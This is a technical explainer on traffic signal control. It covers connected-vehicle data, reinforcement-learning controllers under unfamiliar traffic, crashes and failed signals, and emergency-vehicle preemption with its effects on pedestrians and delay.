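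An optimizer can also plan for uncertainty about arrivals. In *Connected Vehicle Data-driven Robust Optimization for Traffic Signal Timing*, Tan, Ding and colleagues (2024) calculate lower and upper limits on arrivals in each past cycle. For example, if the last connected car to queue was fifth and two more connected cars passed without stopping, at least seven cars arrived. For the upper limit, they assume the highest plausible arrival rate wherever there are no reports, and use connected cars that passed without stopping to tighten the limit. They then choose the timings that minimize worst-case delay, which occurs when arrivals for every movement are at their upper limit.

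In a simulation of a junction in Tongxiang, China, this method beat a version that used only the average estimates. Oddly, the advantage was greatest when a high share of vehicles was connected, which is when sampling error is smallest. The gain therefore probably comes largely from preparing for real variation in traffic, which affects even a junction with perfect detectors.

Mo and colleagues reviewed control methods that don't use learning and listed the lowest share of connected vehicles at which each beat its benchmark. These minimums range from 40 percent for a 2012 method to below 10 percent for one from 2018, although the benchmarks differ. A 2020 method that added stop-line detectors had no minimum. At today's connected shares, a working loop detector and a few connected cars work better together than either does alone, because the loop detects a lone car and the connected cars show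 how far back the queue reaches.

### Retiming a city from a few cars

Data from a small share of vehicles is much more useful when signal timing doesn't have to be decided immediately. Wang, Jerome and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic light optimization with low penetration rate vehicle trajectory data*, retimed fixed signals in Birmingham, Michigan, using only the recorded paths of General Motors vehicles. Most of the city's 34 signals have no detectors.

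Their method first combines weeks of data into one average cycle. A signal with a 90-second cycle runs 3,000 cycles between 10 am and 3 pm over fifteen weekdays. If ten cars arrive per cycle and 6 percent are connected, that gives 1,800 recorded paths, enough to show when in the cycle cars arrive and how far from the signal they stop.

The share of cars that are connected is unknown, so the researchers infer it from delay. A lower assumed share implies more unseen cars, longer queues and a longer predicted delay. They pick the share at which the predicted delay equals the delay the connected cars experienced. The model can then predict how a different signal timing would change delay, and an optimizer searches for a better timing.

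On two of the city's three main corridors, it found possible improvements to the offsets, which set when each signal's cycle starts relative to its neighbours. The city installed the new offsets in late March 2022. The table compares weekdays in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the change, per vehicle and per junction.

| Corridor | Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
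| Adams Road | Delay | 13.89 s | 12.19 s | −12% |
| Adams Road | Stops | 0.44 | 0.36 | −19% |
| Old Woodward Avenue | Delay | 18.29 s | 17.60 s | −4% |
| Old Woodward Avenue | Stops | 0.49 | 0.44 | −11% |

Unlike most of the other results here, these were measured on real streets. There was no comparison corridor, however, so other changes between March and April could have contributed. More than three quarters of the city's signals had not been retimed in over two years, and an old plan is easier to improve on. Around midday the new offsets did not reduce delay on Old Woodward Avenue, where the old ones already worked well.

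The new Birmingham plan was based on data from thousands of cycles, whereas a learned controller that chooses a phase every ten seconds has to act on the current cycle, in which perhaps one connected car is waiting. Wang, Jerome and colleagues caution that sparse data may limit the accuracy of real-time estimates. For an agency with 2 to 6 percent of vehicles connected, the evidence supports using their data for periodic retiming rather than live control. Retiming could also improve the fixed plan that a learned controller falls back on.

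### Who waits longer

In simulations by Zhang, Ishikawa and colleagues, connected cars waited less than unconnected ones, although the reward weighted both equally. The policy could turn the light green in response to a connected car but not an unconnected one. The gap was clear in light and medium traffic. In saturated traffic, the two groups should wait about equally long because they stand in the same queues.

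The researchers present this as an advantage because it gives drivers a reason to get connected, and they imagine a navigation app advertising 30 percent shorter commutes. They add that all drivers gain, which is true against the fixed plan in their test. But an actuated signal with working loops responds to every car that reaches a loop. If an agency removes its loops to save money and relies on connected cars, an unconnected driver at midnight can be worse off than before. The simulations didn't compare either group's results with those under an actuated signal, which would show whether all drivers still gain.

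The gap widens if the objective counts only connected cars. Tan, Ding and colleagues minimize the delay of connected cars, partly to simplify the calculation, but add a penalty for queues left over at the end of the green. Ducrocq and Farhi suggest a reward based only on connected cars, so that a policy could continue learning on the street, where nobody can measure the unconnected ones. Six unconnected cars on a side street would then not affect the reward, however long they waited, whereas the queue-length reward discussed earlier would count all six.

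Ducrocq and Farhi also squared a term in the delay, intending their own reward to encourage fairness. But the formula depends only on each car's current speed, so a car that has stood for three minutes adds as much per second as one that has just stopped. The reward therefore gives no extra protection to drivers who have waited a long time.

A controller can favour one street over another even if its objective treats all cars alike. At one of Seo and colleagues' Tokyo junctions, 3.0 percent of vehicles were connected in one direction and 4.1 percent in the other. With equal queues, vehicles in the second direction would send 37 percent more reports, and a controller that compared raw counts would favour them. New cars are more likely to be connected, so streets where people drive older cars may systematically get too little green time. Estimating the connected share separately for each approach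 would correct much of this bias.

Ahmed and colleagues measured a related trade-off between buses that report how many passengers they carry and other vehicles. One controller gave absolute priority to any movement with a bus in its queue. It cut bus travel times by about 30 percent but increased those of private vehicles by 3.5 to 26 percent. A second controller multiplied each movement's pressure by the average number of people per vehicle. It cut bus travel times by 7.5 to 14.5 percent on average, depending on how full the buses were, and increased those of private vehicles by at most 2.6 percent. When private cars also reported how many people they carried, people driving alone had longer travel times than under ordinary max-pressure control, while cars with three or more people usually had shorter ones.

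Those results do not separate connected from unconnected cars, but they suggest how to limit the harm. A controller can let vehicles that report their position add weight to a movement without letting them override the others. An agency should also measure delay for both groups, using a camera or temporary counters for the unconnected one. An evaluation based only on connected-car data will leave out the drivers most likely to be worse off.

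### False position reports

Position reports can mislead the controller by accident, because satellite positions drift, delivery vans stop at the kerb, and buses wait at stops just before the junction. Seo and colleagues suspect that kerbside parking and bus stops distorted some of their estimates. A deliberately false report exploits the same weakness, since the controller acts on data from vehicles that may benefit from its decisions.

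When fewer vehicles are connected, each report has a larger effect on the estimated number of cars. The simple estimate counts one reporting car as ten when 10 percent of cars are connected, and as 33 when 3 percent are. An estimate that combines the report with the usual arrival rate changes much less, from 5.4 cars to 6.4 in the example above. However, a report of a car stopped far from the stop line still implies a long queue in front of it, so position-based estimates also need checks.

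Authenticating messages with digital signatures lets the receiver verify that a registered device sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the reported position is true. The operator can withdraw the registration of a device that misbehaves. Encryption only keeps outsiders from reading the message. Tan and Yang's privacy scheme, for example, assumes that vehicles follow the protocol accurately, although they may try to learn about one another.

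Detectors can be used to check the reports. If a car reports that it is at the stop line but the loop there senses nothing for ten seconds, either the report or the loop is wrong. If the estimate was 20 cars but only three crossed the loop during a long green, the controller should give less weight to reports from that approach. Repeated disagreement is better evidence than a single mismatch, which may come from a faulty loop. Without detectors, the controller can only compare the reports with one another and with past traffic, and when only 2 percent of cars are connected, there is rarely a second one to compare.

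Privacy protection makes these checks harder. Under Tan and Yang's scheme, the data centre has access only to totals with random noise added, so it cannot single out one implausible car. The noise follows a Laplace distribution whose scale is the largest change that one vehicle can make to the total, divided by a privacy setting, ε. For a plain count with ε = 1, the standard deviation is 1.4 cars. Dividing that count by a connected share of 10 percent to estimate total traffic would raise the standard deviation to 14 cars. Tan and Yang fit their estimates to allow for the noise and report only a marginal loss of control performance, but a junction with very few connected cars can tolerate less noise.

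Like detector faults, false reports can make service worse but cannot cause an unsafe display. The maximum green and the guaranteed side-street green limit how much worse, provided the controller enforces both regardless of the reports. The software can also cap how many cars a single report may add to an estimate. An emergency vehicle's request affects the lights much more than an ordinary position report, so it needs stricter proof of who sent it.

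## Traffic and incidents outside the training conditions

Even with perfect sensor readings, a policy can choose badly when traffic differs from what it was trained on. Demand shifts with weekends, school holidays and football matches, and a crash can close a lane within seconds. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) names demand outside the training set as a key obstacle to using learned controllers on real roads.

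### Why unfamiliar traffic causes trouble

Training fits a Q-network's estimates to the situations that came up in the simulator. If the side street never had more than 12 waiting cars there, the estimate for 30 cars is an untested extrapolation. Suppose that with 30 cars waiting, the true value of keeping the main road green is −40 and that of switching is −25. If the network's estimates are −15 and −18, the policy keeps the main road green when it should switch.

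A signal controller's mistake changes the traffic it must handle next, which is not true in many uses of machine learning. Suppose a policy gives the side street 15 seconds of green a minute, which was enough in training and, by the handbook rule, serves six cars per lane. If eight cars per lane now arrive each minute, twenty extra cars are waiting in each lane after ten minutes, and the policy's estimates are probably less reliable than at the start. A policy that reads queues should lengthen the green, but it learned how to do so from short queues.

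When demand is well above capacity, no controller can do much. Kwesiga and colleagues point out that learned and actuated signals then both behave much like fixed-time ones, because most phases run to their maximum green.

### A blocked road ahead

Suppose a crash at the invented junction closes the road that through traffic from the side street enters. A policy like the one Kwesiga and colleagues trained counts only the vehicles on the approach lanes, so its inputs don't include the closure. As delay on the side street grows, the policy selects a green for 4+8 because that always reduced the delay in training.

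The 70-foot-wide junction has room for two or three stopped cars per lane. Three cars need only 9 seconds of green to enter, so the junction can fill before the 10-second minimum green ends. When phases 2 and 6 turn green, the stopped cars block their path too. Every signal display is legal, and the maximum green limit takes effect far too late to prevent the blockage. Some drivers will hold back from a junction they can't clear, but one driver per lane who enters anyway is enough to block it.

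Spillback occurs when traffic on an outgoing road backs up into the junction. *Link-Based Multimodal Traffic Dynamics Model in Continuous-Time Framework* (2026) represents it by treating the junction as a small extension of the outgoing road. In the model, conflicting cars and trams cannot enter that space until the backed-up traffic clears.

Spillback can also spoil training. *Traffic Co-Simulation Framework Empowered by Infrastructure Camera Sensing and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a policy with a reward based on queue length. When the queue grew beyond the range of the sensors, the reading stayed at "full" whatever the policy did, so the policy never learned that a green light helps.

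Adding the outgoing roads to a policy's inputs makes it possible for the policy to learn to avoid spillback, according to *Congested Urban Networks Tend to Be Insensitive to Signal Settings* (2020), but does not guarantee it. A fixed rule is more dependable. When a detector at the start of an outgoing road shows that the road is full, the action mask can remove the phases that feed it. The mask has to act before the green starts, because the minimum green alone is long enough to fill the junction.

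### One demand pattern or several

Kwesiga and colleagues tested how far a policy's training traffic can differ from the traffic it later controls. They described demand by origin–destination patterns, which give the hourly number of vehicles going from each entry to each exit. They trained one policy on pattern A and another on patterns A, B and C, then ran both on patterns that neither had been trained on. They compared both with an actuated signal whose timings were optimized for each test pattern, an advantage that a real signal would lack when demand shifts unexpectedly.

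The two policies performed about equally well on pattern A, the familiar pattern behind the 11 to 32 percent cut in delay mentioned earlier. The cut was smallest for through traffic on the main road, at 11 to 14 percent, and reached about 30 percent for through traffic on the side street.

The researchers measured the difference between traffic patterns with an index that is 0 for identical patterns and approaches 1 for very different ones. On pattern E, which is 0.216 from pattern A, both policies beat the actuated signal on most movements. On pattern D, which is 0.603 from A, the single-pattern policy caused more delay than the actuated signal for eastbound through traffic and eastbound left turns. The policy trained on three patterns still beat the actuated signal on most movements in pattern D, but it was slightly worse on two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour, which add little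 to the total delay in its reward.

Training on several patterns had only small drawbacks. The policy took about 1,250 simulated hours to settle instead of 500, and it lost a few percentage points on two left turns under pattern A. But the experiment can't fully separate the benefit of variety from that of similarity, because pattern D is only 0.349 from pattern B, which the second policy had trained on. The results are also limited because the junction was hypothetical and the simulated drivers were uncalibrated. The experiment covered only demand between 50 and 105 percent of capacity, which excludes the severe overloads that follow a crash.

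### Training for the worst pattern

Ordinary training on several patterns maximizes the average result, which can hide a very bad one. Suppose a policy produces average delays of 20, 20 and 80 seconds under three patterns, and another produces 40, 45 and 50. The first has the better average, 40 against 45, but drivers under the third pattern would much prefer the second. Distributionally robust training aims for the second kind of policy. It looks for the policy parameters θ that maximize

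J_worst(θ) = min over k of J_k(θ)

where J_k(θ) is the expected total reward under demand pattern k.

Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, applied this idea to a simulated grid of nine junctions with block lengths from central Athens. They worked in three stages. First they trained a policy on evenly spread traffic. Then they froze it and trained a second network to make its job as hard as possible. Every ten minutes, this second network received the average speed and density at each junction and chose weights w_k for mixing eight demand patterns:

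λ_mix = Σ w_k · λ_k

Here λ_k is the list of inflows in pattern k. The second network received a higher reward the longer vehicles waited, so it learned which mixtures the policy handled badly. Finally, the researchers froze the second network and continued training the policy on the mixtures that network chose.

One pattern came from drone recordings of Athens traffic, and the researchers designed the other seven. Each had 5,000 vehicles an hour. The longest average queue across these eight patterns fell from 105 vehicles to 51, and the lowest average speed rose from 4.7 to 6.5 metres per second. On a ninth pattern, which neither policy had trained on, the average queue fell from 66 vehicles to 38.

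These gains are large, but the comparison does not show how much of them came from choosing the worst cases. The original policy had trained on a single pattern, and the retrained one also trained for about 28 percent more simulated time. Pei and colleagues did not test a policy trained for equally long on a plain mixture of the eight patterns, which might have produced much of the same improvement. They also did not compare either policy with an actuated signal.

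Judging by eye how closely traffic resembles the training conditions can be misleading. The original policy's longest queues came under the Athens pattern, which Pei and colleagues describe as relatively balanced and which therefore looks close to the training traffic. After retraining, the worst results came under a pattern that had not been one of the two worst before. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that the second network never updated its choices against the improved policy.

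### Networks the policy has never controlled

Training a new policy for every junction takes a lot of computation, so some researchers train on small road networks and use the trained policy unchanged on larger ones. Shi, Devailly and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control*, trained on randomly generated networks of two to ten junctions. Their program, RGLight, represents signals, lanes, connections between lanes and vehicles as points in a graph. All signals share the same neural-network parameters, so the same policy can run on a road network of any size.

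RGLight takes a weighted average of two sets of value estimates. One set, weighted at 60 percent, predicts the average future reward of each choice, as in ordinary Q-learning. The other predicts the whole distribution of possible rewards, including how bad the outcome might be.

The researchers then doubled the traffic on a network outside the training set. The table gives total delay on their scale, so the values are useful only for comparing controllers.

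| Controller | Normal traffic | Doubled traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time plan | 789 | 4,059 |
| Switch when more cars are stopped than moving | 380 | 6,201 |
| Separate DQN for each signal | 1,258 | 5,258 |
| Earlier graph method, average estimates only | 288 | 2,963 |
| RGLight | 244 | 2,504 |

The simple switching rule had half the delay of the fixed plan in normal traffic but was by far the worst controller when traffic doubled. Good results in ordinary traffic are therefore poor evidence of how a controller, whether hand-written or learned, will cope with a surge.

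Shi and colleagues also ran the RGLight policy on models of Manhattan, with 75 signals, and Luxembourg, with 22. In the mildest test, where 20 percent of vehicles lacked position and speed data, RGLight cut travel time compared with fixed-time control by 49 percent in Manhattan but by only 25 percent in Luxembourg, where the streets are more irregular. The researchers did not test an actuated signal.

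On a network of four junctions, the researchers traced some of the differences between methods to how often the signals changed phase. The earlier graph method switched about every 9 seconds on average and caused gridlock. A version using only the distribution estimates switched about every 33 seconds and held up traffic on the busy roads, while RGLight switched about every 17 seconds. A 10-second minimum green and 4.4 seconds of clearance would have ruled out the fastest switching, so the gap between them might be smaller on a real controller.

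### Crashes and closed lanes

*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) simulates traffic with two random road blockages per simulated hour, which drivers pass at about 8 km/h. Some drivers learn of a blockage from radio, road signs, phones or the queue itself and may take another route, which spreads the disruption to other junctions.

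The table gives average travel times in seconds, without and with blockages. The greedy rule gives green to the phase with the most approaching vehicles. FMA2C is a learned method in which regional programs set goals for the programs at individual junctions.

| Network | Fixed-time | Greedy rule | DQN | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grid, 16 junctions | 205 / 214 | 145 / 161 | 146 / 192 | 216 / 234 |
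| Cologne, 3 junctions | 76 / 117 | 135 / 158 | 92 / 150 | 88 / 127 |
| Cologne, 8 junctions | 115 / 129 | 85 / 93 | 86 / 102 | 98 / 109 |
| Ingolstadt, 21 junctions | 295 / 309 | 302 / 334 | 243 / 263 | 253 / 282 |

With blockages, a learned controller was fastest only in Ingolstadt. In the other networks, a fixed plan or a one-line rule did better, even though the learned controllers' figures are averages over their best run of consecutive training episodes.

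Rodrigues and Azevedo found that including crashes in training helped at a single junction. Across whole networks, however, Nguyen and colleagues found that policies trained without blockages often handled them better than policies trained with them. They suggest that the policies trained with blockages had adapted to the particular ones they encountered. The policies' inputs also did not indicate when a road was blocked, so they had to use the same strategy for normal and disrupted roads.

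Letting a policy keep learning after installation can also delay drivers while it adapts. When a trained DQN on the artificial grid was switched to traffic with blockages and continued training, average travel time rose from about 150 seconds to nearly 400, then recovered gradually, with large swings.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that current methods are not ready for reliable use on real roads. They assumed values for simulated drivers' awareness of crashes, and they also left out actuated control. Still, their results support letting traffic-centre staff switch off the learned policy once they know of a crash, provided the staff have tested the replacement plan under similar conditions. In Ingolstadt, switching to the fixed plan would have made things worse.

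### Dead signals

Signals themselves also fail. Residents of Newark, New Jersey, reported 94 malfunctions at 67 junctions between August 2020 and May 2022, according to Yang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *MalLight*. No policy can control a dark signal, but the junctions around it can send less traffic towards it. MalLight trains them to do so by changing the reward of each working junction i:

r_i = −P_i − Σ w_j · P_j

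P_i is the junction's own pressure, here the difference between the numbers of cars queuing on its incoming and outgoing lanes. The sum runs over the dead junctions, and the weight w_j generally decreases with distance to junction j. A working junction next to a dead one therefore loses reward when cars queue at the dead junction, even if its own approaches are clear. The policy also receives the vehicle counts from the dead junctions.

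One of 16 signals was switched off in a simulation of Hangzhou, and four of 49 in one of New York. The table shows how many vehicles finished their trips in an hour. Advanced-PressLight is a learned controller that does not account for the needs of traffic at junctions where the signals are off.

| Network | Controller | All signals working | Dead signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | Fixed-time | 2,923 | 2,653 |
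| Hangzhou | Advanced-PressLight | 4,745 | 4,370 |
| Hangzhou | MalLight | 4,607 | 4,416 |
| New York | Fixed-time | 2,671 | 2,239 |
| New York | Advanced-PressLight | 3,784 | 3,276 |
| New York | MalLight | 3,532 | 3,309 |

At the Hangzhou junction where the signals had failed, throughput fell by 13 percent with MalLight instead of 25.3 percent. The reduction of up to 48.6 percent in lost traffic that Yang and colleagues emphasize is for that junction alone. Over the whole network, MalLight served only 1 percent more vehicles than Advanced-PressLight when signals had failed. With all signals working, it served 3 percent fewer in Hangzhou and 7 percent fewer in New York. MalLight assumes that the operator knows which signals have failed, so it would be sensible to run it only during a failure.

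The simulation assumed that the detectors at a dark junction still work, which may not hold after a power cut. SUMO could not realistically reproduce the confusion at a dark junction, so the simulation gave each driver a 5 percent chance of ignoring cars already inside the junction, and the resulting collisions caused the congestion. In New York, the benefit faded quickly once more than about 15 of the 49 signals had failed, because too few neighbouring signals still worked.

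### Long closures

A flooded underpass or damaged bridge can reduce capacity for weeks, and drivers gradually change their routes and departure times in response. Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Signal Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning Toward Enhanced Resilience*, trained a DQN to set green times while simulated travellers made these changes. Their reward uses the relative area index, which adds up the gap between the disrupted network's performance and its normal level until the network settles. A short, severe disruption can therefore score the same as a long, mild one.

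HEP Journals' *AI-enabled traffic signals help urban road networks recover faster from disruption* (2026), a summary of the study, reports tests in which the researchers cut the capacity of selected roads by 25, 50 or 75 percent in two standard test networks, Sioux Falls and Anaheim. In one severe case in Sioux Falls, the index was 50 to 69 percent lower with the learned controller than with three conventional methods, and the network settled after 38 rounds of adjustment instead of 49 to 70. A round is one cycle in which travellers revise their choices and does not correspond to a calendar day.

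In another severe case, more than half of the improvement over the best conventional method came from using the index itself as the reward. The controller trained on the index scored 4.71, compared with 5.55 for one trained on total travel cost alone and about 6.2 for the best conventional method. The reward mattered this much partly because the researchers judged the controllers by the same index that one of them had trained on.

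None of the three conventional methods was an actuated signal, and the simulation did not cover the safety and operating rules that a real controller must follow. The learned controller also takes each road's capacity as an input. Loops and cameras don't measure capacity directly, so after a closure either a person would have to enter the new figure or the software would have to estimate it from the traffic still getting through.

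## How a signal changes for an approaching emergency vehicle

An ambulance has to slow down at a red light, and if cars are waiting in front of it, it may have to stop until the light changes. Preemption interrupts normal signal operation to give the vehicle a green before it arrives. Cities used it long before learned signal controllers existed. Chesapeake, Virginia, began using preemption with a single fire station in 1979, according to TheBigRedGuide, a fire-industry trade site. The signal controller makes the change using stored settings, so preemption can work the same way whether a timing plan, a gap timer or a learned policy chose the previous phase.

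### Preemption and priority

Priority, usually used for buses, adjusts a signal's normal timing without interrupting the cycle. For example, a late bus might get five extra seconds of green. People often confuse priority with preemption. Parker, in *Va. city rolls out green-light technology for fire trucks, not ambulances*, calls a new system in Richmond "transit signal priority", although it will give fire trucks preemption and only buses priority.

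The difference matters most to pedestrians. American agencies follow the federal Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), whose chapter *Part 4F Steady Stop and Go Operation of Traffic Control Signals* has separate rules for the two. The pedestrian change interval in the table is the flashing "don't walk" time, which lets people already in the crosswalk finish crossing.

| Interval | Changing to preemption | Priority |
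|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Full length | Full length |
| All-red | Full length, with one exception | Full length |
| Walk signal | May be short or absent | At least its minimum; absent only if its vehicle phase is too, or if pedestrians have a phase of their own |
| Pedestrian change interval | May be short or absent | Full length after any walk signal |

As an exception, a signal that has just turned yellow when an emergency vehicle approaches on the same road may go straight back to green without an all-red, because no conflicting traffic has started moving. Once preemption is under way, a yellow may never turn back to green.

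The manual recommends a yellow of 3 to 6 seconds and forbids varying its length from one cycle to the next within a timing plan. Drivers on the main road therefore get a yellow of the same length whether or not an ambulance caused it. The Federal Highway Administration's *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2026) made only technical corrections to the manual on 5 March 2026.

The British equivalent of preemption is called a hurry call. The controller switches to a chosen set of greens, but only after the current green has run for its minimum time and the full interval between conflicting greens has passed. The amber always lasts three seconds. After a pedestrian green, the interval normally includes the time people need to finish crossing, so a hurry call does not shorten that time, whereas American preemption may. Engineers also set how long the controller holds the green and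 how long must then pass before it can respond to another hurry call.

### Detecting the vehicle

In older optical systems, a lamp on the vehicle flashes coded infrared light at a receiver near the signal. The strength of the light roughly indicates the vehicle's distance, and a technician sets the strength at which the receiver accepts the request. Chesapeake has this equipment at 150 of its 187 signalized junctions. Outdoor receivers need upkeep, and Austin, Texas, had trouble weatherproofing and maintaining its pole-mounted ones, according to Daily Dispatch's *Austin First Responders to Get New Traffic-Signal System*.

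Newer systems use the vehicle's satellite position. San Jose's fire trucks, ambulances and police cars have had such a system since 2018. According to StateScoop's *San Jose, California, reports success with AI-powered streets pilot projects*, the software follows vehicles over the mobile network, predicts when they will reach a junction and sends a request to the junction's signal controller.

A third method uses the short-range radio that connected vehicles carry. The vehicle broadcasts a signal request message with its identity, the approach it is on and its expected arrival time. The junction sends back a status message, so the crew can find out whether the request succeeded before they can see the traffic lights. The MUTCD also allows a special light at the junction to show the crew whether the request succeeded.

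### From request to green

In the invented junction, phases 2 and 6 are giving the main road green when an ambulance on the side street sends a request. The controller looks up the stored preemption plan for that approach. The plan usually gives green to both movements on the ambulance's approach, here phases 4 and 7, rather than to the opposing through movements, phases 4 and 8. With phases 4 and 7 green, the oncoming side-street traffic has a red light, so the ambulance can turn left or pull around a queue into the empty opposite lane.

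The controller then has to end phases 2 and 6. They may first have to finish their minimum green, although NTCIP 1202, the communication standard, lets an agency store a shorter minimum for preemption. The signal then goes through yellow and all-red before the side street turns green. The controller skips any phases that would normally run before the side street's.

When requests conflict, the MUTCD recommends serving trains, boats, fire or ambulance vehicles, police cars, light rail and buses in that order, on the principle that the hardest vehicle to stop goes first. An ambulance's request therefore overrides a bus's extra green time, but the ambulance has to wait if a train is approaching a level crossing beside the junction.

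### Why 450 metres

The ambulance has to send its request early enough for the lights to change and for the cars in front of it to leave. The distance is

d = v · (g + y + r + q)

where v is the ambulance's speed, g the remaining minimum green, y the yellow, r the all-red and q the time the queue needs to clear. Take 3 seconds of minimum green, 3 of yellow and 2 of all-red, which suits a main road where traffic does about 27 mph. That makes 8 seconds. Ten queued cars need about 22 seconds, close to the 23 that the handbook's rule of thumb gives. At 15 metres per second (34 mph), the ambulance covers 15 × 30 = 450 metres in the meantime.

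| Situation | Seconds needed | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| No queue, minimum green over | 5 | 75 m |
| No queue, 3 s of minimum green left | 8 | 120 m |
| Ten cars queued, minimum green over | 27 | 405 m |
| Ten cars queued, 3 s of minimum green left | 30 | 450 m |

The queue accounts for most of the distance. Even 450 metres is tight, because the ambulance would reach the stop line right behind the tenth car, and a three-second gap would add another 45 metres. With the invented junction's own settings, a full 10-second minimum green, 4.4 seconds of clearance and an ambulance travelling at 40 mph, the distance is about 650 metres.

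Makers of infrared equipment quote ranges of up to 2,500 feet (about 760 metres), which is enough on a straight, unobstructed road, but a bend, a hill or a tall lorry can cut the range to a fraction of that. Short-range radio reaches perhaps 300 metres on a built-up street and much further on an open road. When the ambulance is detected at 300 metres, it is 20 seconds away. The light changes after 8 seconds, four cars get through in the remaining 12, and the ambulance catches up with the other six. It loses about 10 seconds compared with detection at 450 metres, or one second for every 15 metres that the range is shorter.

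The mobile network has no such limit, but the earlier a green is requested, the less certain it is that the ambulance will reach that signal. If signals stand 150 metres apart, an ambulance 450 metres away has two other junctions to pass first and may turn off at either. Software that knows the route can request all three greens in sequence. Without the route, it has to guess whether the ambulance will reach the furthest signal, and a wrong guess stops cross traffic there unnecessarily. A delayed position report matters less, because at 15 metres per second a two-second delay puts the reported position only 30 metres behind the ambulance.

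When a fire station is next to a junction, the engine starts its trip 50 metres from the lights, too close for any detector to pick it up in time. The signal change therefore needs to start before the engine moves. For the special signals that stop traffic outside fire stations, Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition* (2026) allows staff to start the change by hand from the station.

### A pedestrian halfway across

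Suppose a pedestrian is legally crossing a 70-foot-wide side street during the main road's green, and is halfway across when the request arrives. At the usual American design speed of 3.5 feet per second, the remaining 35 feet take 10 seconds. If the minimum green is already over, the side street turns green after 5 seconds, once the yellow and all-red have run in full. The display is legal, but the pedestrian is still 17.5 feet from the kerb, in front of cars that have just been given a green.

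With 3 seconds of minimum green left, waiting for the pedestrian would turn the side street green after 10 seconds instead of 8, which adds only 30 metres to the detection distance. Someone who has just stepped off the kerb needs 20 seconds, which adds 12 seconds and 180 metres, for a total of 630 metres. Infrared can still reach that far on a good road, but short-range radio in a city usually can't.

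American engineers have argued for years about whether a signal may cut short the pedestrian change interval for an approaching emergency vehicle. The NCUTCD, a committee of practitioners that proposes changes to the manual, drafted a rule against omitting the interval except in certain circumstances. The Federal Highway Administration (2023) later proposed a ban on shortening it for emergency vehicles. The proposal kept the exemption for trains and boats because an ambulance, unlike a train, can slow, stop or steer around a pedestrian. Some commenters wanted the ban to cover trains and boats too. Others objected that the longer delay would greatly weaken preemption or make it useless, especially in congestion. The agency decided it had too little data on the danger to pedestrians or the danger of delaying emergency vehicles, and it dropped the ban.

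The objection has some merit on wide roads, since crossing 110 feet takes 31 seconds. But the ambulance's delay depends almost entirely on how early the request arrives. If the system detects the ambulance 800 metres away, the pedestrian can finish crossing and the ten queued cars can leave without delaying it. Agencies with long-range detection therefore have little reason to use their permission to cut the interval, and agencies with poor detection are the most tempted to use it.

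### Holding, releasing and recovering

The controller holds the green until the vehicle has passed. An optical system detects when the flashing light is gone, a satellite-based system detects when the vehicle has crossed the stop line, and a radio system can receive a cancellation. The controller then runs a full yellow and all-red and switches to an exit phase that the agency chose beforehand, which typically gives a green to the road that has been waiting.

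The delay to other traffic depends on how long that road was red. If cars arrive steadily at a rate q and leave the queue at a rate s, one red of length r causes a total delay per lane of

D = q · r² / (2 · (1 − q/s))

In the example, the main road is stopped for 35 seconds: 5 for clearance, 22 for the side street's queue, 3 for the ambulance and 5 for clearance before the main road's green returns. If ten cars a minute arrive in each lane and one leaves every two seconds once the light is green, the total delay is 153 seconds per lane, or about 17 seconds for each of nine cars. Some of this delay would have happened anyway, because the side street's queue needed a green at some point.

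Delay grows with the square of the red time, so holding the green too long for an emergency vehicle quickly adds delay for the traffic stopped at red. If the controller misses the release and the red lasts 90 seconds, the delay is more than six times as large as with a timely release. This typically happens when an ambulance parks near the junction with its transmitter still on. Agencies can wire the transmitter to switch off when the parking brake is set, and NTCIP 1202 includes a maximum time after which the controller stops honouring a request. For its fire-station signals, Caltrans recommends a red no longer than 1.5 times the time the emergency vehicle needs to get clear.

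On a coordinated road, the signal is also out of step with its neighbours afterwards. If it is 35 seconds behind in a 90-second cycle and may shorten each cycle by at most 15 seconds, it needs three cycles, or nearly four minutes, to catch up. A second ambulance in that time starts the process again, so signals on a busy route to a hospital may rarely be coordinated. An agency that measures only the cars that stopped for the ambulance can easily miss this loss of coordination.

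### Missed, false and competing requests

When a request doesn't arrive, the crew meets an ordinary red light. That is no worse than having no preemption, provided the crew still checks the junction. A driver who has had a green light there many times may check less carefully, which is a good argument for the confirmation light. Software that detects failed equipment, which Chesapeake included in its upgrade, is also needed because a dead receiver sends no alert.

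False requests come from reflected signals, receivers that pick up a vehicle on a parallel street, and satellite positioning errors that place a vehicle on the wrong road. They stop traffic needlessly but harm nobody directly. A request for the wrong approach is worse, because it gives the ambulance a red light when it might otherwise have had a green.

Two emergency vehicles can also need the junction at once. If they come from opposite ends of the side street, one needs phases 4+7 and the other 3+8, and the controller can serve both with 4+8 only if neither has to turn left. If they come from crossing roads and have equal rank, the usual rule is first come, first served. Suppose a fire engine on the main road sends its request from 450 metres, ten seconds after the ambulance did. The ambulance passes at second 30 and the main road turns green at second 35. The five cars queued there take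 another 13 seconds to clear, until second 48. The engine was due at second 40, so it is delayed by 8 seconds. Its crew needs to know that the other vehicle has the green, because two crews who each expect a green could collide.

Drivers get the usual yellow, but it may come when they don't expect it, such as while they are following a platoon through a run of greens. A driver waiting to turn left may have the turn skipped. American signals give no other warning. The MUTCD bans vehicle countdowns and flashing greens before the yellow because research found that they increase crashes. In countries that use countdowns, the controller must either interrupt the countdown or wait for it to finish. An ambulance moving at 15 m/s covers 300 metres during a 20-second countdown.

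More rarely, an emergency vehicle's request arrives just as a signal comes back on after a power cut, and the controller could then send drivers into the vehicle's path. The manual's suggestions include temporarily keeping the signal dark or flashing, and finishing the normal start-up before responding to the request.

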